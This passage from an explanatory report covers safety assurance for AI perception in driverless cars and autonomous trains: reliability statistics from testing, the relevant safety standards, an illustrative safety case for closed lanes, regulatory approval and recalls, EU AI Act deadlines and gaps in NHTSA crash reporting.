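The method then takes the worst case that fits these beliefs. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the chance of failure is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as 120 more summer scenarios would give.

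More winter driving would add little, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how far confidence can rise. The example also assumes that conditions get easier and the software stays the same. A company that moves from city streets to freeways, or retrains its sign reader, has much less reason to believe that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

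The 3/T rule is still useful despite these difficulties. A post on a specialist mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that a calculation under ideal conditions shows how overoptimistic a claim is. If a company has too few hours even when every hour counts, its claim fails without further argument.

### What the standards ask for

Testing cannot supply all the evidence, so safety standards also specify how engineers should analyse, design and check a system. Each road example in the table shows a car driving into a closed lane for a different reason.

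| Standard | Main concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Faults in electronic safety systems across industry | A level switch in a fuel tank fails to close a valve |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in a road vehicle's electronics and software | A memory error erases the closure from the car's records |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Systems that work as designed but misjudge a scene | Every part works, but low sun hides the cones |
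| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | The training pictures included no closures at night |
| EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 | Railway systems, signalling and software | A signalling computer fails to load a speed restriction |

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4. For equipment that runs continuously, level 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard sets such a target for the whole function but does not require anyone to show that the software meets its share of it. Instead, the standard recommends development methods. They know of very few cases in which a developer has adequately shown that the software meets its share.

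Under ISO 26262, engineers first rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could control it. These ratings determine how rigorous the development and testing must be. A driverless car generally needs a stricter rating for control because no driver can intervene.

Most of the road misreadings described so far fall mainly under ISO 21448, because no component had broken. The boundary is less clear when a neural network misreads a sign because its training pictures were poor, since this could count as a fault in development or as a limit of the design. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI, which should make such errors less likely to be missed by both. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to Salako and Muhammad, another standard, UL 4600,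 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind an autonomous vehicle's safety claims.

The railway standards come from CENELEC, a European standards body. Its software standard EN 50716, published in 2023, replaces EN 50128. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), a paper from the University of York, cites an argument by Peleska and colleagues that the CENELEC standards give no concrete route for approving machine learning in autonomous train control. The steps required for written code do not establish how many pictures of a red signal a neural network needs, or what error rate is acceptable.

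Hunter and colleagues found that the railway industry tends to judge safety in retrospect. People who had opened new lines told the researchers that they followed guidelines from earlier routes, which the industry updates after incidents. A camera system that reads signals has no such history, which makes it harder to show that it is safe enough.

Still, some railway rules can become measurable requirements. British guidance expects a driver to be able to see a signal for 4 to 8 seconds before passing it, so at 125 mph (201 km/h) the signal should be visible from 220 to 440 metres away. The York team trained a detector on a public rail dataset and tested it on pictures of green signals 400 metres away. It detected none of them. The check was minimal, but it shows how a developer could turn "the train can see signals" into a claim that a test can disprove.

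### A safety case for closed lanes

A safety case sets out a claim about safety, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. It lets an assessor combine test results with other evidence and see where the argument depends on an assumption.

No amount of evidence could prove the claim "the vehicle will not enter a closed lane", so the claim needs limits. A more useful version is "on freeways in its service area, the vehicle running the current software enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters". The case below is invented and much shorter than a real one.

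| Argument | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The map lists planned closures before the car sets off | Comparison with road authorities' records | Police can close a lane within minutes |
| The software recognises other closures in time to stop | Tests on real and staged closures by day, at night and in rain | Nobody can test every layout |
| The planner keeps the car out of a lane that is probably closed | Simulations and a review of the planner's penalties | Simulated traffic may be too simple |
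| If the car enters anyway, it slows down and leaves safely | Track tests and drills with remote assistants | The software must first detect the mistake |
| The company finds out about every entry | Comparison of the cars' logs with closure records | Both may lack a sudden police closure |

Suppose the cars meet 10,000 closed lanes a year. The map lists 95% of them, and the cars avoid all of those. If the software misses 1% of the other 500, the cars enter 5 closed lanes, or 1 in 2,000, so the claim holds.

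The argument is weakest where the software has to recognise closures that the map does not list. These are often sudden closures, marked by a patrol car and a few cones instead of a long row of signs. A 1% miss rate measured mainly on tidy roadworks would not apply to them. If the software missed 10% of the unlisted closures, the cars would enter 50 closed lanes, or 1 in 200, which is five times as many as the claim allows. Sudden closures weaken both the map and the software, so the two safeguards are not independent.

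Testing this claim is at least feasible. For a function that acts on demand, Ladkin and Littlewood's figures require 300 demands without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. The fleet would meet 300 unlisted closures in about seven months. Staged closures could shorten the wait if they resembled the real ones. A narrow claim about one kind of reading is therefore much easier to test than a claim about all dangerous failures, although the 300 closures may no longer count as evidence after a software update.

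A company can write a safety case that includes only favourable evidence. Salako and Muhammad mention Assurance 2.0, an approach that requires the writer to deal explicitly with "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong. For closed lanes, one defeater would be a car with the current software entering one. The company should decide before launch how many such entries would make it withdraw the claim.

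### Approval before use, correction afterwards

In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of car before its manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA acts when it finds a safety defect. States can also require permits.

Approval can stop a dangerous system before it reaches the road, but problems that the test leaves out are found only later. The EU's test of intelligent speed assistance, for example, gives little weight to errors just after the limit changes. Approval also assesses a system at only one moment, so further checks are needed to find problems caused by a later update or an ageing map.

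Correcting a system already in use draws on experience from real roads, including situations that no tester imagined. However, the public encounters the problems first, even those that a simple test could have found. Correction can also be slow. NHTSA's inquiry into Teslas in glare and fog has been open for more than two years. Waymo took 79 days from the first closed-lane entry in its June recall report to the last software update, and more cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. A restriction, such as California's freeway ban, works faster because the authority doesn't have to wait for a repair.

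Delaying approval can also put people at risk. A union safety official told Hunter and colleagues that closing a railway sends people onto the roads, where the risk is higher. If a driverless car is safer than a human driver, keeping it off the road could also lead to more deaths. That is a good reason to allow limited use while evidence accumulates, but not to skip track tests that take a few days.

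The American system may move somewhat closer to approval. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA expects to use tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable. Such tests would catch a car that ignores an ordinary row of cones. But a company could tune its software to a fixed layout, so testers should vary the details. NHTSA also scheduled a workshop for 5 November on speeding up recalls, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

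### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, postponed these duties. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
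|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products that need outside assessment under other EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Software that helps to control a city's traffic lights could belong in the first row, but the Act leaves cars and trains largely to existing vehicle and railway law. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under those laws. A car's sign reader will therefore not have to meet the Act's requirements directly in August 2028. Its requirements and deadlines depend on vehicle rules.

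### What crash reports leave out

Errors that appear after a system enters use can be corrected only if somebody learns about them. In the United States, the main source of this information is an order requiring named companies to report crashes, currently NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The reporting requirement applies only if the automation was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

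Companies must report a crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems and other automation at Level 3 or above, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle needs towing. These systems have a monthly report for many lesser crashes too, mainly those with damage above $1,000. Applied to the kinds of misreading described so far, the rules give these results:

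| Event | Report required? |
|---|---|
| A driverless car enters a closed lane and hits nothing | No |
| A driverless car passes a school bus while children are boarding and hits nobody | No |
| A Tesla on Full Self-Driving starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time | No |
| The same Tesla hits another car and only dents it | No |
| A driverless car does the same | Yes, monthly |
| Either car hits a cyclist | Yes, within five days |

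Waymo says none of its 11 closed-lane entries this autumn caused a collision. If that is right, the order alone would not have produced any reports of them. They became public in other ways, including through the recall filing, since a company must report a safety defect even if nobody crashes. But a company makes that filing only after it has identified a defect, and a report of each entry could have shown the pattern earlier.

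NHTSA decided in May to keep the order's present scope. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it argues that reporting near-misses would add to companies' work, and describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects. The agency can also use complaints and news reports to investigate incidents without a crash. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out near-misses in general, which are hard to define. It is weaker for closed lanes and school buses, because a company can state plainly whether its car entered the lane or passed the bus.

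NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report mileage, so crash rates cannot be calculated from its counts alone. The agency expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for driverless and other highly automated systems, and about 3,704 for Level 2 driver assistance. The second figure is lower partly because minor crashes involving driver assistance do not have to be reported, so the two figures cannot be used to judge which is safer.

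Researchers have to get the mileage from other sources. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) combined incident counts with industry mileage estimates and found that incidents per million miles for automated vehicles fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Mileage grew 3.3-fold over the same period, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. The order also stopped covering some minor crashes in June 2025, which may explain part of the fall in the rate.

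Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in a letter of 16 June to collect data on mileage, traffic violations, sudden stops and incidents involving school buses (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also criticised Tesla's safety statistics, which count a crash only if Full Self-Driving was on in the five seconds before it. If a driver took control eight seconds before a crash because the car had chosen the wrong lane, the crash would count under NHTSA's 30-second rule but not under Tesla's.

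The senators complain that Tesla regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential. The order lets companies request confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative. A company would normally explain in the narrative that the software had missed a sign or misread a light. Without it, the public record may show that a car hit something at a junction, but not whether a misreading led to the crash.
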